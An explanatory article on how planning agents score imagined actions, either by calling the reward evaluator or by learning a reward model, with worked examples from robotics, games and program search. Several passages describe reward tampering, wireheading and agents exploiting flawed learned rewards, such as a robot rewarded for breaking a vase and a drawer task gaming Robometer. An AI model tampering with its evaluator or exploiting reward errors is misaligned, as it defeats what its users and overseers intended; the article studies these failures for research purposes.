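# Planning with Imagined Actions: Calling the Reward Evaluator or Learning a Model of It

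## How an agent scores an action it has only imagined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do from a numerical reward rather than from examples of correct behaviour. Some of these agents plan before acting. They use a model of the world to predict where each of several courses of action would lead, score each predicted outcome, and take the course that scores best. An agent can score an imagined outcome by running the process that computes its reward, or by using a second model that has learned from past rewards to predict what that process would return.

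Circumstances often determine whether an agent can call the reward evaluator on an imagined action or has to learn a model of it. The rules of chess determine who has won in any final position, even one nobody has reached, so a chess program can score imagined games by the rules themselves. A household robot that works for its owner's approval cannot ask the owner to look through thousands of imagined living rooms, so it has to predict what the owner would think of them.

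### The parts of a planning agent

Suppose the robot's job is to tidy that living room. A *state* describes the room at one moment, including where the toys and the robot are and whether the vase is intact. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) requires a state to contain enough information that, once the agent also knows the future inputs, the history adds nothing to the forecast. An *action* is whatever the robot can do in one step, and a plan is a sequence of actions. The *dynamics model* takes a state and an action and returns the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. The robot can feed the model's output back in with the next action of the plan to produce an *imagined rollout*, a sequence of states and actions that never took place.

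Engineers can sometimes write the dynamics model down from known rules, as with a video game. Otherwise the agent has to learn it. According to the thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned model is imperfect because a finite dataset covers only part of what could happen, and because a model with finitely many parameters can only approximate the dynamics even when the data are complete.

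The *evaluator* is the process that computes the reward. It may be a program, a proof checker, a person or a circuit in a brain. In the running example from Everitt and Hutter (2019), *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. This evaluator is one line of arithmetic that can score any arrangement of rocks and diamonds, real or imagined. Everitt and Hutter write the reward as R(s), a function of the state alone. Other texts let it depend on the action as well, or on the states before and after the action. The versions are formally equivalent, and R(s) is the easiest to read.

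A reward belongs to a single step. To compare whole plans the agent needs one number for each rollout, which is the *return*, the sum of the step rewards with later ones counting for less. If a plan has H steps and the dynamics model predicts the states ŝ₁ to ŝ_H, the return of the imagined rollout is

$$G = R(\hat s_1) + \gamma R(\hat s_2) + \gamma^2 R(\hat s_3) + \dots = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,k-1} R(\hat s_k)$$

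The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. Say the robot loses a point in each of the first two steps, while toys still litter the floor, and gains 10 in the third, when the floor is clear. With γ = 0.9 the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. With γ = 1 it is 8. With γ = 0 only the first step counts, so the return is −1 and the robot would rather take an action with a higher immediate reward. As Gammelli and colleagues point out, discounting also keeps the sum finite even for a rollout that never ends, provided rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.

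The *value function* is easy to confuse with the reward. V(s) estimates the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards, given the way it will behave. Standing next to the toy box with an armful of toys may earn nothing in that step and still have a high value, because a reward is one step away. The two quantities are tied together by a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. When each action has a certain result, it reads

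$$V(s) = R(s') + \gamma V(s')$$

where s′ is the next state; when the result is uncertain, the right-hand side becomes an average over the possible next states. A planner that cannot afford to imagine everything up to the end of the job can stop after H steps and add γ^H V(ŝ_H) for the part it has skipped. If the rollout does run to the end, adding up the rewards is enough.

An agent may learn to predict both quantities. A *learned reward model* predicts the evaluator's output for one step, and a learned value function predicts the sum over all the steps to come. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains why it helps to keep both, as the game-playing program MuZero does. Suppose the value falls from 10 to 2 between two neighbouring states of a rollout, with no discounting. The two estimates are consistent if the agent expects a reward of 8 on that step, and inconsistent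 otherwise. The agent needs a separate prediction of the step reward to tell which is the case.

The last part is the *planner*, the procedure that decides which plans to try. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) makes the same distinction: the world model (another name for a dynamics model) predicts the consequences of hypothetical actions, and the planner determines how candidate plans are generated, evaluated and improved. A planner's *search budget* is the number of rollouts it may examine before it must act. Planners vary widely in how many they use. The one in that paper examines 9 per decision, while its strongest competitor examines 9,000.

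### Two procedures that differ in one line

With these parts in hand, the design in which the agent calls its evaluator looks like this:

```
PLANNING WITH THE EVALUATOR
1. Observe the current state.
2. Propose a plan: a sequence of H actions.
3. Run the dynamics model to get the imagined states s1 ... sH.
4. Score each imagined state:  r = EVALUATOR(s)
5. Add up the discounted scores. Remember the best plan so far.
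6. Go back to line 2 until the search budget runs out.
7. Carry out the first action of the best plan, then start again.
```

And this is the design with a learned reward model:

```
PLANNING WITH A LEARNED REWARD MODEL
1. Observe the current state.
2. Propose a plan: a sequence of H actions.
3. Run the dynamics model to get the imagined states s1 ... sH.
4. Score each imagined state:  r = REWARD_MODEL(s)
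5. Add up the discounted scores. Remember the best plan so far.
6. Go back to line 2 until the search budget runs out.
7. Carry out the first action of the best plan, then start again.
```

The two procedures differ only in line 4. In the first, this line requires query access, meaning that the agent can get the evaluator's reward for any state it can describe, without visiting that state. In the second, it requires earlier training in which the agent saw states together with the rewards the evaluator gave them.

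This structure is common. Everitt and Hutter's basic planning algorithm rolls out every possible policy (a rule that assigns actions to states), sums the rewards for each, and keeps the policy with the highest total. No real planner could try every policy, so the search has a budget. The scheme in Gammelli and colleagues accounts for uncertainty about the dynamics by drawing K plausible dynamics models, rolling the same plan through each, and averaging the K returns. Line 4 then runs K times as often for every plan, which adds little work if the evaluator is a formula but a great deal if it is a person.

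Two robotics systems come close to being pure examples of the two procedures. Both use a dynamics model that works on a compressed numerical code for each camera image and never predicts pixels. *AdaJEPA* (2026) trains its model on recordings that contain no rewards. At planning time the user supplies a picture of the goal, the system encodes it, and a fixed formula scores each imagined state by its squared distance from the goal's code, so no reward predictor has to be trained. The example isn't perfectly clean, because the code in which the formula measures distance is learned. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) gets neither a goal picture nor a reward from the environment during planning, so it trains a small reward predictor beforehand, freezes it, and uses it to score the imagined states.

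In *JEPA-TTT*, when conditions changed, the version with a frozen dynamics model predicted a higher return for a plan that did worse in the environment. Letting the dynamics model adapt restored the right order, although the reward predictor stayed the same. A bad ranking can therefore come from line 3, where the agent imagines the wrong future, or from line 4, where it misjudges a correctly imagined one. *Reward-model error* refers only to line 4, and is the gap between what the learned reward model predicts and what the evaluator would return.

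This example isolates line 4 by giving the tidying robot a perfect dynamics model and only three plans to consider. Each number below is a whole plan's score, so we can ignore discounting.

| Plan | What the robot would do | Evaluator returns | Learned model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Put the toys in their box and wipe the table | 10 | 9 |
| B | Put the toys in their box and leave the table | 6 | 6 |
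| C | Sweep everything into a cupboard, breaking the vase | −5 | 12 |

If the robot can call the evaluator, it calls it once for each action, gets 10, 6 and −5 for A, B and C, and carries out A. If it has only the learned model, it gets 9, 6 and 12 and carries out C. The robot imagines the same three futures in both cases, including the broken vase. The learned model scores A one point too low and B exactly right, and it ranks those two correctly, but it scores C 17 points too high.

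### Why this is not the choice between model-based and model-free learning

The distinction between calling a reward evaluator and learning a model of it is easy to confuse with the much better-known one between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning, because both involve the word "model". *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as reversible access to the dynamics. An agent with a model can return to the same state repeatedly and try a different action each time, much as people do in their heads, whereas a model-free agent has to continue from the state its last action led to.

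Q-learning, a standard model-free method, shows what follows for rewards. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After every real step it moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just experienced:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The r in the formula is a reward the agent received for something it did. Such an agent doesn't imagine outcomes, so it has none to score and never faces the choice in line 4.

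The term "model-based" doesn't specify whether an agent calls a given reward function or learns to predict the reward. Moerland and colleagues note that the reward function is technically part of the model, but they concentrate on the dynamics because the reward is usually easier to learn, adding only one more number to the prediction. Gammelli and colleagues describe both designs in a single chapter. Their planning scheme learns the dynamics and sums rewards from a given reward function. In Dyna-Q, an extension of Q-learning that trains on both real and imagined experience, the learned model predicts both the next state and the reward. They add in a footnote that one could equally learn just one of the two.

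The dynamics and the reward can be known or learned independently. A chess program has both built in. *AdaJEPA* learns its dynamics but calculates its scores with a formula, and *JEPA-TTT* learns both the dynamics and the reward. An example of the remaining combination, known dynamics and a learned reward, would be a robot arm that practises in an exact physics simulator but has to learn to predict how its user will rate the finished work.

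The literature uses the term "model-based" inconsistently, which can mislead readers. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) reserves it for problems in which the reward function and the transition probabilities are both available from the start. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* uses it for an agent that cannot query its true reward function about hypothetical cases and must learn about it by observing it in operation. These two uses make opposite assumptions about where the scores come from. Moerland and colleagues are stricter in a different respect, requiring a model-based learner to store a learned policy or value function for the whole state space. By that standard, the tidying robot is planning but not doing model-based reinforcement learning, because it works out a plan and then discards it.

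### What depends on the source of the score

Whether an agent calls the reward evaluator or learns a model of it affects efficiency. Everitt and Hutter mention faster learning as a side benefit of query access, because the agent has only the dynamics left to learn, but each call takes time. If each rollout needs one score and a score takes a second, the 9 rollouts of *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* take nine seconds and its competitor's 9,000 take two and a half hours. An agent that has learned how a room behaves can reuse that knowledge for a task it has never practised, but *World Action Planner* (2026) states that something must be able to evaluate rewards on the unseen task. In that paper's robot system, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, does this by judging success from the final state. The choice may also affect what the agent is trying to do. *Model-based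 RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that an agent which plans with learned predictions of reward is generally trying to do something other than maximise its reward signal. Everitt and Hutter's remedies for reward tampering also rely on query access. An agent tampers when it raises its reward by interfering with the evaluator, its inputs or its training feedback instead of doing the task.

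## Calling the evaluator during planning

The control algorithm PETS calls its reward evaluator on every state it imagines. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) trained it to predict the next state from the current state and action, but gave it the reward function r(s, a). They tested it on several problems, including the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

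PETS begins by proposing a sequence of actions, which here means how much force to apply to each joint at each step. To allow for errors in its dynamics model, it makes P copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward with one of five neural networks, which have all learned from slightly different samples of the robot's experience. Each network outputs a probability distribution over next states and, as *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) explains, the particle moves to a state drawn from it. The reward function scores every step of every particle's path, and the action sequence gets the average total:

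$$\text{score}(a_1,\dots,a_H) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{k=1}^{H} r(\hat s_k^{(p)}, a_k)$$

PETS then samples more action sequences close to the ones that scored well, and carries out the first action of the best one. A search over 200 sequences, with 20 particles and 25 steps, would call the reward function 100,000 times before the robot moved. This is practical if the reward is a simple formula, such as forward speed minus a penalty for effort.

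On the half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times less experience than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times less than Proximal Policy Optimization, two standard model-free methods. We can't attribute all of this difference to the known reward, because the other two methods also had no dynamics model to plan with.

### What the designer has to reveal

Query access should be feasible in many applications, according to Everitt and Hutter, because the reward function is usually a computer program. What the designer has to reveal depends on what the agent already knows. They write the reward as R(s; Θ), where R is a general formula that the agent always knows and Θ is a set of parameters that fills in the details. In their world of rocks and diamonds, the parameters are the points for each object in the goal area:

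$$R(s;\Theta) = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so Θ_diamond is +1 and Θ_rock is −1. If the agent knows these values from the start, it has query access. It can calculate, without moving anything, that two diamonds and a rock would earn 2 − 1 = 1.

If the reward function is unknown, the agent knows that rocks and diamonds affect the reward but not by how much. The designer grants query access by revealing Θ. The agent may still not know the dynamics, such as what happens when it pushes a rock against a wall.

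The remaining case is a *modifiable* reward function, whose parameters are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter place each parameter on its own tile of the grid, and it flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. To grant query access, the designer tells the agent the formula and which two tiles hold the parameters. The agent can then distinguish the arrangement of objects from the parameters used to score it. If the agent imagines walking over the rock tile and then delivering two diamonds and a rock, the altered evaluator would return 3, while the current parameters give 1. Current-evaluator planning uses the score of 1, and Everitt and Hutter propose this method as a protection against tampering.

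### What a call requires, and what it costs

The evaluator has to accept the agent's representation of a state. A program that counts diamonds on a grid can't read the string of numbers a neural network produces by compressing a camera image. Everitt and Hutter mention two remedies: train the reward function on the agent's representation, or define the reward in terms of the agent's observations. If the reward function is trained, the resulting network is the evaluator itself rather than a model of it, so an agent that calls it gets exactly the reward it would receive, whether or not that reward reflects what the user wanted.

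The evaluator must also be computable for states that have not occurred. Suppose a robot fills bags of rice, and its reward depends on how close each bag comes to a kilogram. A scale can't weigh an imagined bag, but if the robot's dynamics model predicts the weight, the robot can apply the rule that turns weight into reward. If the prediction is wrong, the robot will calculate the reward for the wrong weight, even though the rule is exact.

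Calling the evaluator during planning can also take too long. An agent with 10 possible actions that plans 4 steps ahead faces 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 end states. At a millisecond per call, scoring them all takes 10 seconds. If a person has to judge each one and needs a minute for it, one decision takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, which is more than four working weeks. Each further step of depth multiplies the number of end states by 10. Scoring the intermediate states as well adds only 1,110 calls. A planner can sample some of the plans, as PETS does, or limit its calls, but it can't search this tree exhaustively with a person as its evaluator.

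A planner that can freely call an exact evaluator may still need a learned value function if the reward comes too late for its search to reach. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from only the rules. The rules score a finished game as −1, 0 or +1 but assign no reward to positions in the middle of a game, and a search from the opening has almost no chance of getting to the end. AlphaZero therefore trained a neural network on games against itself to predict the final result from any position, and used those predictions to guide its search. The predictions let it search selectively. It examined 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for the leading program Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games.

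### How much learning a known reward saves

In a world with 100 states and 10 actions, a table of rewards for every state-action pair has 100 × 10 = 1,000 entries. A table of the dynamics also needs a probability for each possible next state, so it has 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 entries. An agent that already knows the reward therefore has only about 1 percent fewer numbers to learn.

An agent that can call the evaluator doesn't have to learn the rewards, but these are easier to learn than the transition probabilities. If the reward is always the same for a given state and action, a single visit reveals it, whereas estimating a transition probability near one half to within about 0.05 takes around 100 visits. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that learning the reward is typically not what makes reinforcement learning need so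 much data. An agent that doesn't know the dynamics has to try every important state and action many times anyway, and it can learn the rewards as it does so. This limits how much query access can speed up learning, which Everitt and Hutter list as a side benefit.

The saving is larger when rewards are sparse. Suppose only one of the 1,000 entries is above zero. At a millisecond per call, an agent with query access can check the whole table in one second and then focus on learning a route to the rewarding state. Without query access, it first has to find the reward by exploring. Jin and colleagues note that an agent moving at random can take exponentially long to reach a remote corner of its environment.

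Knowing the reward function also helps when observing rewards is expensive. A robot that inspects bridges can compute the penalty for falling off one, but if it learned only from experienced rewards, it would have to fall to learn the penalty. Knowing the function is useful, too, when it changes often. Designers commonly adjust a reward function by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want, and an agent that learned the old rewards needs new examples after each adjustment.

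*Reward-free exploration* takes this last case to its extreme. In the first phase, the agent explores without seeing any reward. In the second, it can no longer act in the world and must produce a good policy for any reward function it is given. It needs query access to that function because it has no past rewards to learn from.

The difficulty is to explore well without knowing what will matter. Jin and colleagues have the agent make up its own temporary rewards:

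1. For each state and each time step, the agent pretends that being in that state at that step earns 1 and everything else earns 0. An existing reinforcement learning algorithm then finds policies that get there.
2. The agent draws policies at random from this collection, follows them, and records what happens.
3. From the records it estimates the transition probabilities.
4. When a real reward function arrives, it plans with those probabilities and that function.

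Some states are so hard to reach that the agent will never collect enough data about them. The method can safely ignore these states because no policy reaches any of them with more than a tiny probability, so each one can add very little to the expected return.

This flexibility requires more practice episodes. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the shortfall in return we will accept. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an agent that knows in advance which reward it will pursue needs about SAH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that preparing for every possible reward takes at least about S²AH²/ε², which is S times as many. In the 100-state world, exploring once could therefore start to take fewer episodes than exploring separately for each task after roughly 100 different rewards. The guarantee for their own algorithm grows with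 H⁵ instead of H², so it takes more rewards before the algorithm is guaranteed to save episodes. These are worst-case figures, and a particular environment may require far fewer episodes.

A count that grows with the square of the number of states is impractical for a robot with a camera. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the two phases to problems where a limited set of features describes each state and action. For a method of this type, *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) quotes a count of order d³H⁶/ε², again without the logarithm, where d is the number of features. This count does not depend on the number of states.

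### Letting the agent read its reward function

An agent that can see how its reward function works can use more than the function's output. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that most agents instead get the function as a black box that returns a reward only for their current situation. They propose writing it as a *reward machine*, a small diagram of states and arrows that the agent can read. In the simplest version, each arrow has a condition and a number. When the condition becomes true, the machine moves along the arrow and outputs the number as the reward.

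One of their examples is a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the robot steps on a decoration at any time, the machine stops and gives no reward. The same step in the environment can therefore receive different rewards depending on the machine's state, as *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) also notes. For example, the reward for walking into the office is 1 if the robot has coffee and 0 if it doesn't.

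The agent can exploit this after every real step by computing the reward the machine would have given in each of its other states. Suppose the robot enters the office before it has found any coffee. An ordinary Q-learner stores one experience, a step with reward 0. With the reward machine, it also stores a second, in which the same step from u₁ has reward 1. The robot therefore learns about delivering coffee before it has ever picked any up. The method needs no dynamics model because the movement really happened and only the machine's state is hypothetical. A model-free agent can thus benefit from calling its evaluator on a case that did not occur, even though it never imagines a rollout.

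Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the idea on a half-cheetah that had to run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 per lap. DDPG, a standard model-free method, performed no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing. With the additional experiences, it averaged 9 laps by the end of training. On another task, which gave a reward only when the cheetah reached the end of a track, the cheetah reached the goal in only some runs with the same addition. The extra experiences in that task contained hardly any rewards either, so they helped little.

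An agent can also plan over the reward machine alone, before it takes a step. In the machine for the coffee task, with a discount factor of 0.9, state u₁ has a value of 1 because the next transition gives the reward and ends the task, and u₀ has a value of 0.9. Toro Icarte and colleagues turned such values into small bonuses for progress. The bonuses sped up ordinary Q-learning in grid worlds but did not help in environments with continuous states.

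The extra experiences require more computation, because at each step the agent makes one update for every machine state instead of a single update. A reward machine also has finite memory, so it can represent "coffee, then office" but not a reward that depends on how many times the robot has ever visited a room.

### Searching for programs and proofs

Some planners don't need to predict what an action will lead to, because the candidate is itself what the user wants. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for computer programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which language models propose changes to existing programs, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the promising ones go into a database from which the next proposals start. The user writes the evaluator, a function called `evaluate` that takes a candidate and returns one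 or more numbers. If the user wants the largest possible graph with a certain property, the function runs the candidate program to generate a graph, checks the property, and returns the graph's size. The search needs no dynamics model, so errors in predicted outcomes can't mislead it.

On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which Novikov and colleagues call the first improvement in 56 years on the standard method for that setting.

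Such a search can use a slow evaluator if its proposals are good, because it then needs fewer of them. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, drew millions of samples from small language models and needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from stronger models, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating one candidate. At that rate, evaluating 1,000 candidates would take 100,000 compute-hours. The user can reduce this total by ordering the tests from easy to hard, so that bad programs fail before they reach the tests that take the most compute.

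Others have since built open-source systems with the same design. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites EvoX, from March 2026. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another and compares it with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve under equal evaluation budgets. Without equal budgets, the comparison would favour whichever system scored the most candidates. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to another engineering problem, improving code for a form of encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The system compiles and scores each candidate, and returns only correct, high-ranking programs to the database.

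An evaluator that runs in a second may have taken months to get right, and the resources used per call don't include that work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions.

For proofs, most of the work of writing an evaluator is already done. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, no matter who or what proposed the steps. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives the example of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which in 2024 solved four of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, though they took much longer than human contestants are allowed. A checker's verdict is a very sparse reward, since a proof with one gap fails just as nonsense does, and a rejection doesn't show where to look for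 a valid proof.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* also notes that this approach is limited in complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science, which often lack an evaluator that is clear, low in noise and takes few resources to run. Novikov and colleagues describe a similar limit for AlphaEvolve, which can't handle tasks that require manual experiments.

### When the reward is a person's reaction

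Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide the reward function from an agent, since someone had to program that function. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that an agent in a complicated world may have no such function to call. Suppose the tidying robot earns its reward when its owner is pleased with its work. The owner reacts to the finished room, so the robot can only predict that reaction while it plans.

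Even if the owner had time to judge imagined rooms, they would be judging descriptions, which may leave out what would have annoyed them. A designer could instead define the reward as 1 if the owner presses an approval button and 0 otherwise. The robot can easily call this evaluator on any imagined future, but its dynamics model must then predict whether the owner will press the button, which is as hard as predicting whether the owner will be pleased.

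## Learning a model of the evaluator from experienced rewards

The tidying robot can't query its owner about imagined rooms. Byrnes assumes the same limitation in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. His example is someone who expects not to enjoy a film a second time but likes it even better, which they could only find out by watching it again. An agent in this position has to collect rewards as it acts and train a predictor on them.

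### Training the predictor

The training loop has four steps:

1. The agent acts, and after each action it stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. It adjusts its reward model until the predictions fit the stored rewards.
3. It uses the reward model to score the states in its imagined rollouts.
4. It acts on the best plan, stores the new rewards, and goes back to step 2.

Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, learn the reward by minimising squared error. If the agent has stored N examples, and R̂ is a network with adjustable parameters θ, training looks for the θ that minimises

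$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat R_\theta(s_i,a_i) - r_i\right)^2$$

Suppose three rooms look identical to the robot, and the owner has rated them 10, 10 and 7. The best prediction is the average, 9, which leaves a mean squared error of (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. Alternatively, the network can output a probability distribution over rewards, and we can train it by choosing the θ that makes the stored rewards most likely. If the distribution is a bell curve of fixed width, both methods give the same θ.

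If the reward only records success or failure, the predictor can be a classifier. *WoVR* (2026) trains a small network to estimate the probability p that a robot's camera image shows a completed task. The training loss is −log p for an image of a success and −log(1 − p) for any other image, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The robot then practises in imagination, and the classifier scores the images that the dynamics model predicts.

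*Dream to Remember* (2026) applies a similar classifier to the compressed codes its dynamics model predicts, because imagined practice needs a reward that the robot can compute without querying the environment. A rollout ends once the classifier's confidence in success exceeds 90 percent, so that the robot can't keep collecting reward for a task it has already finished.

Agents of the Dreamer family also predict reward from a compressed state. As *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) explains, DreamerV3 turns each observation into a code and combines it with a running memory of earlier steps. From this combined state it predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also reconstructs the observation, which forces the state to retain information about what the agent saw. To imagine a step, the agent predicts the next state and then the reward from that state, without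 generating an image. But the reward model can't use details the compressed state has lost, such as a small crack in the vase.

Dreamer trains a policy in advance on imagined rollouts, an approach *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls background planning, rather than searching for a plan when it acts. The policy therefore depends heavily on the reward model. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023), in *DreamSmooth*, note that DreamerV3 uses real rewards only to train its models, so its policy learns what is worth doing entirely from predicted rewards.

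### Rewards from human comparisons

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observe that people are generally poor at training agents with numerical rewards. A designer can instead show the owner two short recordings of the robot and ask which is better. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes the usual way to turn such choices into a reward model. The predicted rewards in each recording are added up, and the difference between the totals determines how likely the person is to prefer recording h to recording h′:

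$$P(h \text{ preferred to } h') = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{t} \hat R_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t} \hat R_\theta(s'_t,a'_t)\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Van Roy calls the logit choice model. If the totals are 3 and 1, the formula gives a probability of about 88 percent that the owner will choose the recording with 3. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each actual choice. The loss is 0.13 if the owner chooses that recording and 2.13 if the owner chooses the other, in which case training narrows or reverses the gap between the totals.

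The owner is the evaluator here and the network is a model of the owner, unless the designer makes the network's output the agent's actual reward.

Comparisons between recordings of equal length don't determine the zero point of the rewards. Adding 1 to the predicted reward of every step raises both totals equally and changes none of the probabilities. Such a shift does no harm if the planner compares plans of the same length, but it could make a long plan look better than a short one just because it has more steps.

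A more serious problem, which Van Roy describes, is that people also consider where a recording is leading. Suppose one recording shows the robot carrying toys towards their box and another shows it carrying them away, and both end before it puts them down. Under the formula, a person who cares only about tidied toys would be indifferent. A real owner would prefer the first recording, so training assigns a reward to carrying toys towards the box. The same mistake affected an agent that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human comparisons. A player has to climb a ladder to get a key, and the agent stalled at the top. Van Roy suggests adding the value of the final state, V(s_T), to each recording's total and learning the reward and the value together.

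### Why a planner keeps reward and value apart

MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, Go, chess and shogi, predicts both the reward of each imagined step and the value of the state it leads to. Besides revealing whether a fall in value is due to a reward, the two predictions together can score a plan that stops before the job is done. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, give the score that another planner, TD-MPC2, assigns to a plan of H steps:

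$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h \hat R(z_h,a_h) + \gamma^H \hat Q(z_H,a_H)$$

Here z is the compressed state and Q̂ estimates the return from taking an action in that state. Suppose the reward model predicts a loss of one point in each of the three steps the robot takes to carry toys across the room, and Q̂ estimates a return of 10 after that. With γ = 0.9, the plan's score is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. A planner with only the reward model would score the same plan at −2.71 and leave the toys where they are.

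Value predictions also go out of date sooner than reward predictions. The value of a state depends on what the agent will do next, so it changes whenever the agent's behaviour improves. The reward for a given step changes only if the evaluator does, so the agent can still train its reward model on its earliest experience.

An agent can look for places in its rollouts where the reward and value predictions disagree, and adjust one to fit the other. Byrnes points out that this only makes the predictions consistent with each other. The agent needs experienced rewards to tie them to what the evaluator returns.

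### Actions never taken, and features that go together

A reward model has no data on actions the agent has never taken. Leike and colleagues note that machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only for inputs similar to their training data, but planning requires accurate rewards for states the agent has never visited. The agent won't explore good states if their predicted rewards are too low, and it may choose harmful ones if the predictions are too high.

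Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, measured how badly predictions can transfer. They trained reward models on one of five text environments, which include household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, and tested them on the others. Their measure of error depends on the correlation ρ between predicted and true rewards:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

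The error is 0 for a perfect correlation and about 0.707 for no correlation. The model trained on the shopping environment had an error of 0.242 there but 0.707 on the household tasks, so its predictions for those tasks contained no useful information. The error of models trained on a single environment rose by an average of 138 percent in environments they had not been trained on. A model trained on all five environments had an overall error of 0.282, which suggests that much of this rise came from missing training data.

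One response is to send the agent where its predictions are least certain. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) trains several world models and gives the agent a bonus for going where their reward predictions differ. The bonus, combined with a change in which past experiences the agent trains on, led to faster learning, particularly when rewards were sparse. It is less suitable for a robot that is unsure about the penalty for breaking a vase, because it could encourage the robot to break one.

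Even plentiful data may fit several reward models equally well. Suppose that in every room the owner has rated, the floor was clear exactly when the toys were in their box. The owner gave 10 to those rooms and 0 to the others, and the robot's reward model has the form

$$\hat R = w_{\text{floor}}\cdot(\text{floor clear}) + w_{\text{box}}\cdot(\text{toys in box})$$

with each feature equal to 1 or 0. Any two weights that add up to 10 fit the ratings perfectly. If the robot imagines sweeping the toys into a cupboard, the floor is clear but the box is empty, so the predicted reward is w_floor. That could be 10, 0 or anything in between. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't settle it. The robot needs a rating of a room in which only one of the features is present.

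Robometer, a learned reward model for robots, makes an error that fits this pattern. *CriticHack* (2026) used it to train a robot on a drawer task and found that its success test accepted 73 percent of successful attempts and 89 percent of attempts in which the robot acted on the wrong object. A model that detects a drawer opening without checking which object the instruction named would produce this result, although these rates alone can't establish what Robometer had learned to detect. Successes and wrong-object failures both increased in all five training runs with Robometer. In five runs that used the simulator's true record of task completion as the reward, successes increased at least as much and wrong-object failures didn't change. The runs shared the task, layout and training method, so the learned reward probably caused the increase in wrong-object failures.

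Large general-purpose models also make errors that a person would easily catch. In *RoboReward* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above the towel. It gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

### When the evaluator changes

Stored rewards describe the evaluator as it was when the agent received them. If the owner gives 900 tidy rooms a 10, then decides that they look sterile and gives the next 100 a 4, a squared-error fit to all 1,000 ratings predicts 9.4 for a tidy room. Discarding the old ratings would leave the robot with only 100 examples to learn from, and it would lose whatever in them is still true.

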